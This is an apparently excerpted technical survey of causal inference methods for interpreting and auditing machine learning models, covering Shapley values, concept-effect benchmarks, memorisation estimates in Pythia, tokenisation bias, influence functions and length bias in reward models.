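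In another test, the network was trained only on male students and scored 0.939 on female students, while a competitor scored 0.906. Adjusting for gender can't explain this result, because gender didn't vary in the training data. The student dataset allows a more direct test, since researchers can choose its mix of people. They could build a training set in which gender and a trait are correlated, train the network with and without the layers, and test both versions on a set in which gender and the trait are uncorrelated. A third version, with random vectors in the dictionary, would show whether the dictionary's contents matter.

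### A training objective that depends on the learning rate

Instead of adding a layer, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, turn the front-door formula into a training objective for image classifiers. The mediator is the feature vector h(x) that the first part of the network computes from image x. Because x fully determines it, P(h(x) | x) is 1, and the formula reduces to

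Σ_x′ P(y | h(x), x′) P(x′)

The data contain no cases that pair one image's features with a different image x′, so this sum has the same positivity problem that arises with activations. The paper therefore takes P(y | h(x), x′) to be the network's prediction for x after one training step on x′. It averages these steps over a sample of images and trains the network to predict well after the averaged step.

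A training step on another image differs from conditioning on that image. The researchers choose the size of the step, called the learning rate, and as it approaches zero, the supposed causal effect becomes the network's ordinary prediction. The effect of an image on its label can't depend on that setting. The objective closely resembles MAML, an established method that trains a network to do well after a small update, and the paper presents its derivation as a causal explanation of why MAML works. Its experiments test the classifiers on kinds of images absent from training. The results can show that the objective helps a network generalise, but that evidence doesn't depend on the formula.

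## Measuring the effect of an input feature or a concept in the text

Anyone who can run a network can change its input and observe the output, but whether the result answers the question depends on what the input represents. A number in a form is simple to change by itself, but it is harder to change one property of a text, such as whether it is negative about a restaurant's service, without changing others.

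### The number in the form and the fact in the world

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's feature from the number entered into the model. A loan applicant's income depends partly on age, but an analyst can change either input number without changing the other, as with the income model discussed earlier. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how income and age are related among people to find out how these numbers affect the model's output.

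The distinction matters for Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for one prediction among the input features. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the average output, and averages these changes over every possible order. The model can't run without values for the features not yet added, so an analyst has to supply them. The analyst can draw them from their distribution among all cases, or from their conditional distribution among cases that match the features already added.

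Janzing and colleagues compare the two choices on the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. Suppose we want to explain why the output is 1 for the input (1, 1) when the average output is 0.5.

| Features added so far | Average output, ordinary distribution | Average output, conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|
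| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Credit to x₂** | 0 | 0.25 |

The columns differ because every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1. Under the conditional distribution, adding x₂ to an empty set therefore raises the average output by 0.5, while adding it after x₁ does not change the average. The mean of these two effects is 0.25, so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the function never uses it.

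Janzing and colleagues conclude that the ordinary distribution is the right one, since setting some inputs leaves the others as they were:

E[Y | do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here x_T is the set of inputs that the analyst sets, and X_rest is the others, drawn jointly so that they keep their correlations with one another. This is back-door adjustment for X_rest. Unlike in the hospital version, the analyst has the function and can calculate its output at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, even though the data contain no such case.

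SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, uses the ordinary distribution, which is the right choice, but its creators intended it only as an approximation. In 2017 they argued for the conditional distribution, which they found hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues considered a step backwards. The simulations Janzing and colleagues ran add little to their argument. They compare both versions with a "true" credit for linear functions, the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, which is exactly the credit the ordinary distribution gives.

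Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, attributes the misplaced credit to averaging over two causal assumptions. With two features, the conditional version averages the credit each feature would get if x₁ determined x₂ and if x₂ determined x₁. In the example above, the first assumption gives all of the 0.5 to x₁ and the second gives it all to x₂. Each feature therefore gets 0.25, although a model's inputs don't determine each other.

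Some researchers would keep both versions and use the conditional one to study relationships in the data, which is reasonable as long as nobody reads the credits as effects on the model's output. A more serious objection to the ordinary distribution is that it creates impossible inputs, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. The model returns an output for such a person, but it may have learned nothing sensible about the combination. Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. Someone who wants to know how a model treats real applicants still has to leave such cases out or accept that they affect the average.

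### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To calculate a point on the plot, the analyst gives that feature the same value x in all n records, leaves each record's other features z_i alone, and averages the outputs:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ_i f(x, z_i)

The back-door formula for an average outcome is Σ_z E[Y | x, z] P(z). A partial dependence plot uses the same formula, with the model's prediction f(x, z) in place of the average outcome in the data. The plot also gives a causal effect in the world if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, a condition that Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) credit to Zhao and Hastie in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*.

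Suppose a model predicts the success of kidney-stone treatment from the operation and the stone size, and reproduces the rates in the hospital table exactly. Its partial dependence plot gives 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the keyhole operation, the same as the adjusted rates. These figures describe the model correctly regardless of what the hospital failed to record. Using them to forecast patients' outcomes still requires that there was no other confounder, such as surgeon availability, and running the model more often can't show whether there was one. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* likewise treats choosing an adjustment set as necessary for predicting what an intervention would do.

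Features that respond to the plotted one cause a different difficulty. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an artificial example in which parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Apart from random noise,

F = 2P³, S = F − P²

If a model has learned the equation for S perfectly, its predicted salary falls by 1 when P rises from 0 to 1 and F stays the same. If F responds to P as it would in the world, F rises by 2 and the predicted salary rises by 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show the effect with F held fixed, which is the natural direct effect. Computing the total effect also requires the equation for F, which the salary model's weights do not contain.

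The model may also have learned the wrong equation. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data from this example. Its partial dependence plot for income slopes upward, which accurately describes the forest, but the direct effect of income in the equations that generated the data is negative.

For some features, even the direct effect makes no sense. For example, a country's GDP cannot change while its population and GDP per head both stay fixed.

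### What the effect of a concept means

The same problem is much worse in text. Changing "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter" in a restaurant review may also alter the tone, just as swapping "poison" for "season" altered the topic of a request. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out that full access to a network does not solve this problem. Nobody has the review that the same customer would have written after better service. With that review, one more run of the network would show how the difference in service affects its output.

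Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, turn this missing review into a definition. The effect of changing concept C to the value c′ is

effect = E[ N(x) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − N(x_u)

where N is the network's output, u is the customer's experience, and x_u is the review that the customer wrote about it. The average is over the reviews that this customer might have written if C had been different. Averaging the result over many customers gives the overall effect of the concept on the model.

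As with school funding, we still have to decide what else may change. If rude service put the customer in a bad mood and made the remarks about the food harsher, the total effect of changing the service to polite includes the effect of kinder remarks about the food, while the direct effect excludes it. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from a causal graph of the concepts. It holds confounders fixed and lets mediators change, unless the question is about the direct effect.

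Researchers approximate the missing review in three main ways, and each needs its own assumptions:

- **Rewriting the text.** The rewrite has to change the concept, along with any consequences that belong to the effect, and nothing else that the network reacts to.
- **Finding a matching text.** The analyst compares the review with a real one that has the new value of the concept. The two must agree on every confounder, including any that nobody labelled, such as style. A suitable match also has to exist, which is the positivity condition again.
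- **Editing an activation.** The edited part must carry the concept and nothing else, and the network must then behave as it would on the missing review. Full access doesn't guarantee that such a part exists, or that a method for finding features will pick it out.

### A benchmark made from edited reviews

To test methods of this kind, Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the missing reviews by editing 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other crowdworkers per text then judged whether it was positive, negative or silent about each aspect, and how many stars it deserved. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

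The edits can be used to measure how each aspect affects people's star ratings and the output of a classifier that predicts those ratings. The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings | Change in the classifier's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
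| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues read these figures as a sign that the classifier captured the real effects. The effects have the same order for the classifier and for people, but the effect of service is about 45% stronger on the classifier. An accurate classifier can therefore give a concept too much weight, so the concept's effect on the model needs to be measured separately.

An explanation method is given only the original review and must predict how a given edit would change the classifier's scores for one to five stars. Its error is the distance between the predicted change and the change the human edit caused, averaged over pairs of texts. The benchmark uses one distance for the direction of the change, one for its size, and one for both together.

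A very simple baseline did best. It picked at random another review with the desired labels, such as good food, good ambiance and now also good service, and ran the classifier on it. Most of the published methods did worse, including several that work on activations. One of them, which repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use to detect the concept, tied with the baseline on the direction of the estimated effect.

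The comparison was partly unequal because the baseline used the target value of the concept and predicted labels for all four aspects, while some competing methods used neither. Two of the activation methods could only remove a concept, so they could not represent a change from bad service to good. Still, the result shows that having access to the weights did not make up for not knowing which texts to compare.

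The human edits are also imperfect, because crowdworkers often had to change much of a review to reach their goal. Some of the change in the classifier's output may therefore come from the new wording, and a method can score lower for failing to predict this side effect.

### Matches, rewrites and edited activations compared

Wu and colleagues got much better results from activation edits by training a substitute network that imitates the original classifier on ordinary reviews. Training also reserves part of the substitute's hidden layer for each concept, so that copying in the "good service" part from another review makes the substitute imitate the classifier's output on text edited to describe good service. When they trained it on human edits, the error in explaining an LSTM, an older type of network, was 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier method. But the edit works because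 training put the concept in that part of the substitute's hidden layer, so it doesn't show where the original classifier stores the concept.

They also had GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, write the missing review. The error for the same network was 0.49 when the prompt included human edits as examples, and 0.76 when it included pairs of matched reviews instead. Matched reviews differ in many details besides the concept, and GPT-3 presumably changed such details too when it followed those examples.

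Gat and colleagues compared rewrites with matches on five classifiers, including two versions of Llama 2. They also trained an encoder to find good matches by placing a review close to rewrites that change only the chosen concept and far from rewrites that change a different one. The table gives the average error over all classifiers, distances and aspects, with either one comparison text or the average of ten.

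| Comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match chosen by the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on predicted labels (the 2022 baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
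| Match on propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Rewriting is much more accurate than matching. The small model's lead over ChatGPT may be partly due to the benchmark, because the model was trained on the same kind of human edits that the benchmark counts as correct answers. Matching is up to a thousand times faster than rewriting, which matters when there are millions of predictions to explain. Today's language models write far better than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the gap in accuracy between rewriting and matching has probably grown.

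Most of the error in matching comes from a lack of comparable reviews. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited texts to the pool of candidates, the encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The last row of the table, which uses propensity scores, is further evidence of this. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a unit gets the treatment, which here means that a review has the new value of the concept. In a hospital, similar patients may get different treatments by chance, but a review's words reveal whether it praises the service. The score is therefore nearly always close to 0 or 1 and is of little use for finding reviews that are alike in other ways.

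Averaging ten texts partly cancels accidental differences, but it doesn't remove a habit that all ten rewrites share. Gat and colleagues prove that comparisons with approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts in the right order of effect on average, but the proof assumes that the approximate texts produce the same average output as a true intervention. A rewriter that makes every complaint longer as well as stronger may not meet this condition. For a second benchmark, on people's positions on topics such as abortion, they used GPT-4's rewrites as the correct answers, so methods that share GPT-4's habits would look better than they are.

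### When the rewrite changes too much

Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, state the assumptions behind using a model to rewrite text. They want a model's prediction, such as a person's occupation, not to depend on an attribute like gender. The attribute must be recoverable from the text and whatever else is known, or there is no guarantee that the rewriter will remove it. The rewriter must also produce the text that would have existed if the attribute had been different. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption, because training data rarely contain both versions of the same text.

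A rewriter may also change the obvious words and miss subtle ones. Cotta and Maddison therefore use one prompt to remove every trace of the attribute from a biography and another to add a randomly chosen value. They repeat this several times and take a majority vote over the predictions. Across six datasets, the procedure reduced bias more reliably than telling the model to be fair. This is good evidence that the predictions depend less on the attribute, but it doesn't show that each rewrite changed only the attribute.

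Passing both sides of a comparison through the rewriter can correct some of the unwanted changes. Suppose we want to measure how much a reward model, a network that scores replies during the training of a language model, rewards politeness. Suppose also that a blunt reply scores 1.0, politeness adds 0.3, and tidier grammar adds 0.5. The rewriter tidies the grammar of any text it receives, so the polite rewrite scores 1.8, and comparing it with the original reply gives an effect of 0.8. If the rewriter then turns the polite version back into a blunt one, the result also has tidy grammar and scores 1.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, the correct effect.

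This correction works only if the side effect is the same in both directions. If the rewriter lengthens replies to make them polite and shortens them to make them blunt, and the extra length adds 0.2 to the score, the corrected estimate is 0.5. An experimenter can check for this by measuring the length of both rewrites, and can request new rewrites if the lengths differ. The experimenter doesn't need an observational formula, because they can always produce and score more text.

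### Labels as instruments for concepts

*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) adapts the method of instrumental variables instead. It studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts from an image (such as the colour of a bird's wings) and then predict the label (the species) from those concepts alone. The concept annotations can be misleading. If annotators tend to mark wings as black in dim photographs, dim light affects both the image and the annotation, and the network may learn to predict black wings whenever a picture is dark.

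Bahadori and Heckerman write the annotated concept as c = d + h(u), where d is the part that is related to the species and u is the confounder, here the light. They assume that u is independent of the label y. Averaging the annotations for each label then removes the influence of u, apart from a constant:

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + constant

In practice, every photograph of a species gets that species' average annotations. The network learns to predict these averages from the image and then the label from the averages.

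The independence assumption is doubtful for birds, because ducks appear against water and woodpeckers against bark. The label also fails the exclusion assumption on the paper's own graph, which includes a direct arrow from the label to the image to allow for unlisted concepts. The synthetic test could not reveal either problem, because it omits this arrow and draws u independently of y. In that test, the corrected concepts were closer to the true ones, and more data did not fix the uncorrected ones.

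The method trains a new network and replaces each bird's features with its species' average, so it does not estimate the effect of a concept on an existing network. If the females of a species are brown and the males black, the network learns to output the same mixture for both. Because the averages were calculated from the species, they may predict it very well, but they are a poor guide to whether the wings in a particular photograph are black. If the bias comes from dim light, brightening the photographs and annotating them again would address it without any of these assumptions.

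### Using a network to adjust for what a text contains

Back-door adjustment has a clearer role when the question is about the outside world rather than the network. For instance, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) ask in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* whether reading the news on a phone rather than a computer changes how often people share articles. An article's topic may influence both the choice of device and sharing, and a researcher with old records can't assign the devices at random. Full access to a language model wouldn't answer the question, but a model can help measure the topic for the adjustment.

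Their method uses a ready-made language model to convert each text into a vector, called an embedding, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. The autoencoder has 128 features, 32 of which are active for any text. A regression then selects features that predict the treatment, adding more until a statistical test finds no evidence that the rest would improve the prediction. Finally, the method adjusts for the selected features by either matching or double machine learning. Matching divides each feature's values into bins and compares treated and untreated texts that fall in the same bins. Double machine learning combines a model of the treatment with a model of the outcome.

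These estimates depend on the usual back-door conditions and two more. The text must predate the treatment, so that the treatment can't have affected it, and the features must together retain everything in the text that confounds the comparison. They need not be the network's one true set of features.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect was 2. In one test, the confounder was whether a post to an internet newsgroup was about computers. Posts about computers had an 88% chance of treatment, compared with 50% for other posts, and being about computers also raised the outcome by 0.5. A harder test used EU laws, each with up to five confounding subjects. The table shows the average error and the share of treated texts that matching could use.

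| Adjustment | Newsgroups: bias | Kept | EU laws: bias | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | | 0.286 | |
| Topic model, matching | 0.115 | 2.2% | 0.034 | 20.9% |
| All autoencoder features, matching | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.034 | 0.3% |
| Selected autoencoder features, matching | 0.031 | 15.3% | 0.031 | 0.4% |
| All autoencoder features, double machine learning | 0.048 | | 0.132 | |
| Embeddings, double machine learning | 0.187 | | 0.291 | |

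On the newsgroups, adjusting for the autoencoder's features removed most of the bias. Adjusting for the raw embeddings was worse than not adjusting, even though the features come from those same embeddings. Zhong and colleagues suspect that simple regressions can use the topic more easily once the autoencoder has separated it out. On the EU laws, an older topic model based on word counts did about as well and kept far more of the data.

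When only a small share of the texts is usable, the estimate may not hold for the whole collection. Matching on all 128 features left only a few dozen treated newsgroup posts. The estimate stayed close to 2 because the simulated effect was the same for every post. If phones encouraged people to share sports news but not politics, the estimate from a few dozen unusual articles could be very different from the effect in the whole collection. Selecting features kept more posts, but the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true effect in only 65 of 100 simulations, and never with double machine learning.

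Researchers can detect some of the method's failures. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the autoencoder to 32 features, the selection step chose nearly all of them in the harder tests, a sign that the autoencoder was too small. They also had a language model describe the selected features. Where religion was the confounder, the procedure often chose a feature described as explicit references to Bible verses, as one would hope. Researchers can't use these checks to find a confounder that left no trace in the text. For example, younger readers may use phones more and share more of whatever they read. If the articles don't reveal a reader's age, age would bias every estimate of the kind shown in the table.

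## Measuring the effect of training choices without retraining

Suppose a language model recites a paragraph from a news article. Activation patching can show which components produce the recitation, but it can't show whether the model would have recited the same words if it had been trained without the article. That depends on the weights that the different training would have produced, and patching only changes activations in the trained network.

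In principle, training is as transparent as the network. Each step takes a batch of texts, calculates the gradient of the loss on them and adjusts the weights θ:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · ∇L(θ_{t−1}, batch t)

Here η is the learning rate. A developer who kept the data, the code and the random seeds could leave the article out and repeat every training step. But each question would need another training run, and the compute required is an obstacle. Observational methods therefore have a use here that they don't have for activations.

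### Memorisation as an effect of training

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define how strongly a model has memorised a text x at training step c as

memorisation = Y_c(x; trained on at step g) − Y_c(x; never trained on)

Y is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text. The records of a training run contain only the first term.

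A common alternative counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. As Lesci and colleagues point out, this assumes that the model could not have completed the text without training on it. The assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but it can fail badly for other texts. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model that completed 74.4% of one set of test sequences verbatim, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data.

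### Difference-in-differences with four numbers

Lesci and colleagues estimate the missing term with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They compare texts in a batch with held-out texts, which the model never trains on. The invented figures below are average log-likelihoods per token.

| | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −2.9 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
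| Held-out texts | −3.0 | −2.8 | +0.2 |

The batch's own change of 0.5 overstates memorisation, because the model was also getting better at text in general. The gap between the two groups afterwards, 0.4, overstates it too, because the batch was 0.1 easier to begin with. If the batch had improved only as much as the held-out texts, it would have reached −2.9 + 0.2 = −2.7. It in fact reached −2.4, so the estimated effect is 0.3. In general,

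effect = (change in the batch) − (change in the held-out texts)

The estimate rests on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on the batch, the model's average log-likelihood on its texts would have changed by as much as it did on the held-out texts.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a batch has no effect before it happens. People may react early to a law that they expect, but a training run can't react to a batch that it hasn't reached.

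Developers normally shuffle the training data, which makes parallel trends much more plausible than in most economic studies. If the held-out texts are also a random sample from the same source, the difference between the groups after training is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Subtracting the earlier measurements can still reduce the noise, because some texts are harder than others throughout training. This lowers the variance of the estimate only if the correlation between the texts' scores before and after training exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance falls to a tenth.

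Shuffling doesn't guarantee that the held-out texts are comparable to the training texts. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, removed near-duplicates from the training data, but Lesci and colleagues took their held-out texts from the original validation set. Some of those texts may closely resemble training texts. The model would then improve on them when it trained on the near-copies, and the estimate of memorisation would be too low. Difference-in-differences removes only gaps between the groups that stay constant during training.

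Researchers can partly check for this. Before the model reaches a late batch, it has trained on neither that batch nor the held-out texts, so the two curves should run in parallel. Batches the model has not yet reached could also replace the held-out texts as the comparison group, since they were deduplicated in the same way as the batch being studied.

### Memorisation in the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the log-likelihood of 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pythia's developers had published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The measurements require forward passes over about 3.2 billion tokens per model. The first pass through the training data covers about 200 billion tokens and also requires backward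 passes, so the measurements take about half a percent as much compute as the training.

A batch's effect was strongest immediately after the model trained on it. This initial effect was larger early in training, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. Each batch's effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass, many batches had no statistically detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates overwrite what the model learned from earlier batches, while the small updates at the end overwrite less.

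Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from a 410-million-parameter model.

The average effect can be near zero even if the model has memorised some texts in the batch. Each group of 1,000 batches contributed only 100 texts to the sample. If the model had memorised one text in a thousand, a sample of 100 would include none of the memorised texts about nine times out of ten. A publisher who wants to know whether the model memorised one article therefore needs a different method.

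Pythia's developers had earlier found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues, who found that position matters, attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. Later experiments, described below, support Lesci and colleagues' finding.

### Words on either side of a vocabulary cut-off

Before training a model, developers choose its vocabulary, the strings of characters it will treat as single tokens. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one token; otherwise it may receive "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) ask how much including a string in the vocabulary changes the probability that the trained model gives to the string's characters.

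Strings inside the vocabulary are more common than those outside it, so comparing the two full groups would be misleading. But the usual algorithms add strings one at a time, which produces a ranking that the developers cut off at a chosen size, such as 32,000. Byte-pair encoding, for instance, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. The strings ranked 31,999 and 32,001 are about equally common, but only the first gets its own token.

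A regression discontinuity design measures the jump at such a cut-off. Lesci and colleagues took a window of 5,000 strings around it and fitted

Y = α + β · rank + ψ · W

where Y is a string's log-probability averaged over the contexts in which it occurs, and W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The term β · rank accounts for the gradual change as strings become rarer, and ψ is the jump.

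In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, the fitted log-probability at the cut-off was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside it. This jump of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. When the vocabulary was built with WordPiece instead, the jump was 2.51. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. A perfect model would show no jump, because how a string is split into tokens doesn't affect how often people write it. Yet after a sharp early drop, the jump in the smaller model grew as training continued.

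The estimate was unstable with windows smaller than 500 strings but became stable with at least 1,000 strings on each side. Fitting more flexible curves instead of a straight line gave similar results, although these curves also fitted noise.

The design could still go wrong in several ways:

- **Something else changes at the cut-off.** This would happen if developers chose the vocabulary size to bring in particular words. A round number fixed in advance makes it unlikely.
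- **The curve bends near the cut-off.** A straight line could then mistake the bend for a jump.
- **One string's treatment affects another's outcome.** If "he" and "hello" are both in the vocabulary, the model gets fewer separate examples of "he". Lesci and colleagues left out strings contained in longer vocabulary entries for this reason.

The result also applies only to strings near the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues suggest that it may extend further, because the fitted lines are nearly flat. But the jump was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings at the cut-off are more common, so the effect may not be the same for very frequent words. The estimate also doesn't show what would happen if developers doubled the vocabulary, because that would change thousands of tokens at once.

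Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because developers of open models rarely publish the ranking beyond the cut-off. They could therefore have tested the effect directly by training one more small model and choosing at random which strings near the cut-off got their own token. Comparing strings with and without their own token in that model would have required no assumption about the shape of the curve.

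### Randomising part of a training run

Anyone planning a training run can build in this kind of randomization from the start. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text, to which they added texts such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each added text to appear between 0 and 256 times. The texts that appeared 0 times serve as the held-out group, and they differ from the rest only by chance. Existing models trained on ordinary data don't allow this comparison, because a sentence that appears often in that data may also be simpler than one that appears once.

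Wei and colleagues also trained six smaller models in which the additions appeared during only part of the run. A model given the additions only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one given them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout. This supports the Pythia finding about order but does not test the exact estimates, because Wei and colleagues used different models and repeated many of the texts.

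Researchers can run several experiments in one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten into a single run, changing 1.8% of the training data in total, and reproduced the main results of five earlier studies. The model's accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments.

One experiment in a shared run can change the result of another. To check for this beforehand, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training an existing checkpoint on the data for one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference among the ten experiments. The test can detect interference, because training a checkpoint on the answers to an easy science benchmark raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points. They recommend shared runs for small, narrow changes, because an experiment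 that replaces much of the data could affect everything else.

For a planned training run, random assignment is better than either observational design. It takes little extra work and requires fewer assumptions. The observational designs are for models that are already trained.

### Smaller training runs

Retraining a small model is the natural choice for questions about a general tendency rather than one finished model. It can also handle changes that affect the whole dataset, which leave a single run with no untreated group. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) trains small models on text from artificial languages and compares setting a property of the data with selecting datasets that happen to have it. Selection also favours languages that tend to produce the property, which confounds the property's effect with the language's.

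*CausalMix* (2026) uses earlier small runs to estimate the benefit of changing the mixture of training data. It adjusts for recorded background variables with double machine learning. Developers wouldn't need that adjustment if they ran new small runs with randomly drawn mixtures.

Neither approach guarantees that the result holds for a large model. The Pythia memorisation patterns carried over well from small models to large ones. The tokenisation effect, however, shrank from 2.88 to about 1 as model size increased, so an estimate from the smallest model would have been much too high for larger ones. Some effects don't appear in small models at all. In the experiments by Bordt and Pawelczyk, adding maths problems to the training data produced reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters.

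### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate the effect of a single training example without retraining, much as attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a component. They combine the gradient of the loss on the output under study, the gradient of the loss on the training example, and the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights would move if the example counted for slightly less. The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but language model training usually stops before that. Researchers also approximate the curvature because calculating it exactly takes too much computation.

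Two influence methods can also disagree because they measure different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple image classifier that has a single best solution, which allows the effects to be calculated precisely. Removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings of the training data. Rankings based on one further training step were almost unrelated to rankings based on training to a new optimum. A researcher who asks which examples "influenced" an output therefore has to specify what would have been done with those examples instead.

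Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on small language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For the test cases that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the share reached 86%. For facts, it was at most 35% with one collection of training text and 26% with another. In the second collection, about two thirds of the top sentences for one method mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

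The influence scores for facts may still be correct, because sentences about Paris alone may help a model learn that Paris is in France. Testing this would require removing the top-ranked sentences, retraining the model and checking whether it still knew the fact. But the result means that a high score is weak evidence that a text states the fact, which matters if somebody wants to pay or blame the text's author.

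A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025), calculates the influence exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as training, and one calculation for an output predicts the effect of removing any set of examples. This makes it a better choice than retraining for comparing many sets. However, the prediction is linear, so it adds up the effects of removing each example individually. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, removing one changes almost nothing, and the sum can miss the effect of removing both. Redundant attention heads cause the same problem in patching.

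The scores also apply only to one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that rankings may not carry over to a run with a different random seed, and that the method's validity depends on how the developers trained the model. A single run is the right target in a dispute about a particular finished model, but an average over several runs is more useful for deciding which data to collect next.

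### Testing an estimate with a few retraining runs

A few direct experiments can test whether an observational estimate is trustworthy, without retraining from the start. For example, to check the memorisation estimates for Pythia, whose first pass has 95,000 steps, a researcher could load the checkpoint from step 80,000, replace 1,000 randomly chosen texts in the next 1,000 batches, and train to the end of the pass with everything else unchanged. This takes about 16% of the compute used for the first pass. The average difference in log-likelihood on the removed texts between the original model and the new one is their average memorisation, which should agree with the difference-in-differences estimate for the same batches.

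Replacing only a few texts leaves the rest of the training almost unchanged, and choosing them at random avoids testing only the easy cases. The researcher should also repeat the continuation without replacements to see how much the scores vary by chance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that randomness makes even retraining without one example an unreliable standard. Averaging over 1,000 texts reduces this noise.

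Two or three such tests at different points in training would support using the estimates for the batches in between. If the observational estimate were always lower than the experimental one, the first thing to check would be whether the training data contains near-copies of the held-out texts, since these would cause that error.

### When people prefer longer answers

Confounding also affects the data that developers use to align models with people's preferences. Typically, annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that the chosen answers tend to be longer and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length. The reward model may learn to reward length instead of quality.

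Whether it is correct to adjust for length depends on why some answers are longer. Suppose that annotators approve of 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones, whether or not the answers cite sources. Suppose also that 80% of answers with sources are long, compared with 20% of those without. Annotators then approve of 56% of answers with sources and 44% of those without. Among answers of the same length, approval does not depend on sources, so adjusting for length removes the whole gap of 12 percentage points.

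Adjusting for length is right if the answers with sources happened to come from a wordy model. If adding the sources made the answers longer, length is a mediator, and the 12 points are part of the effect of adding them. The records would look the same in both cases. The same ambiguity would affect an adjustment layer inside the reward model.

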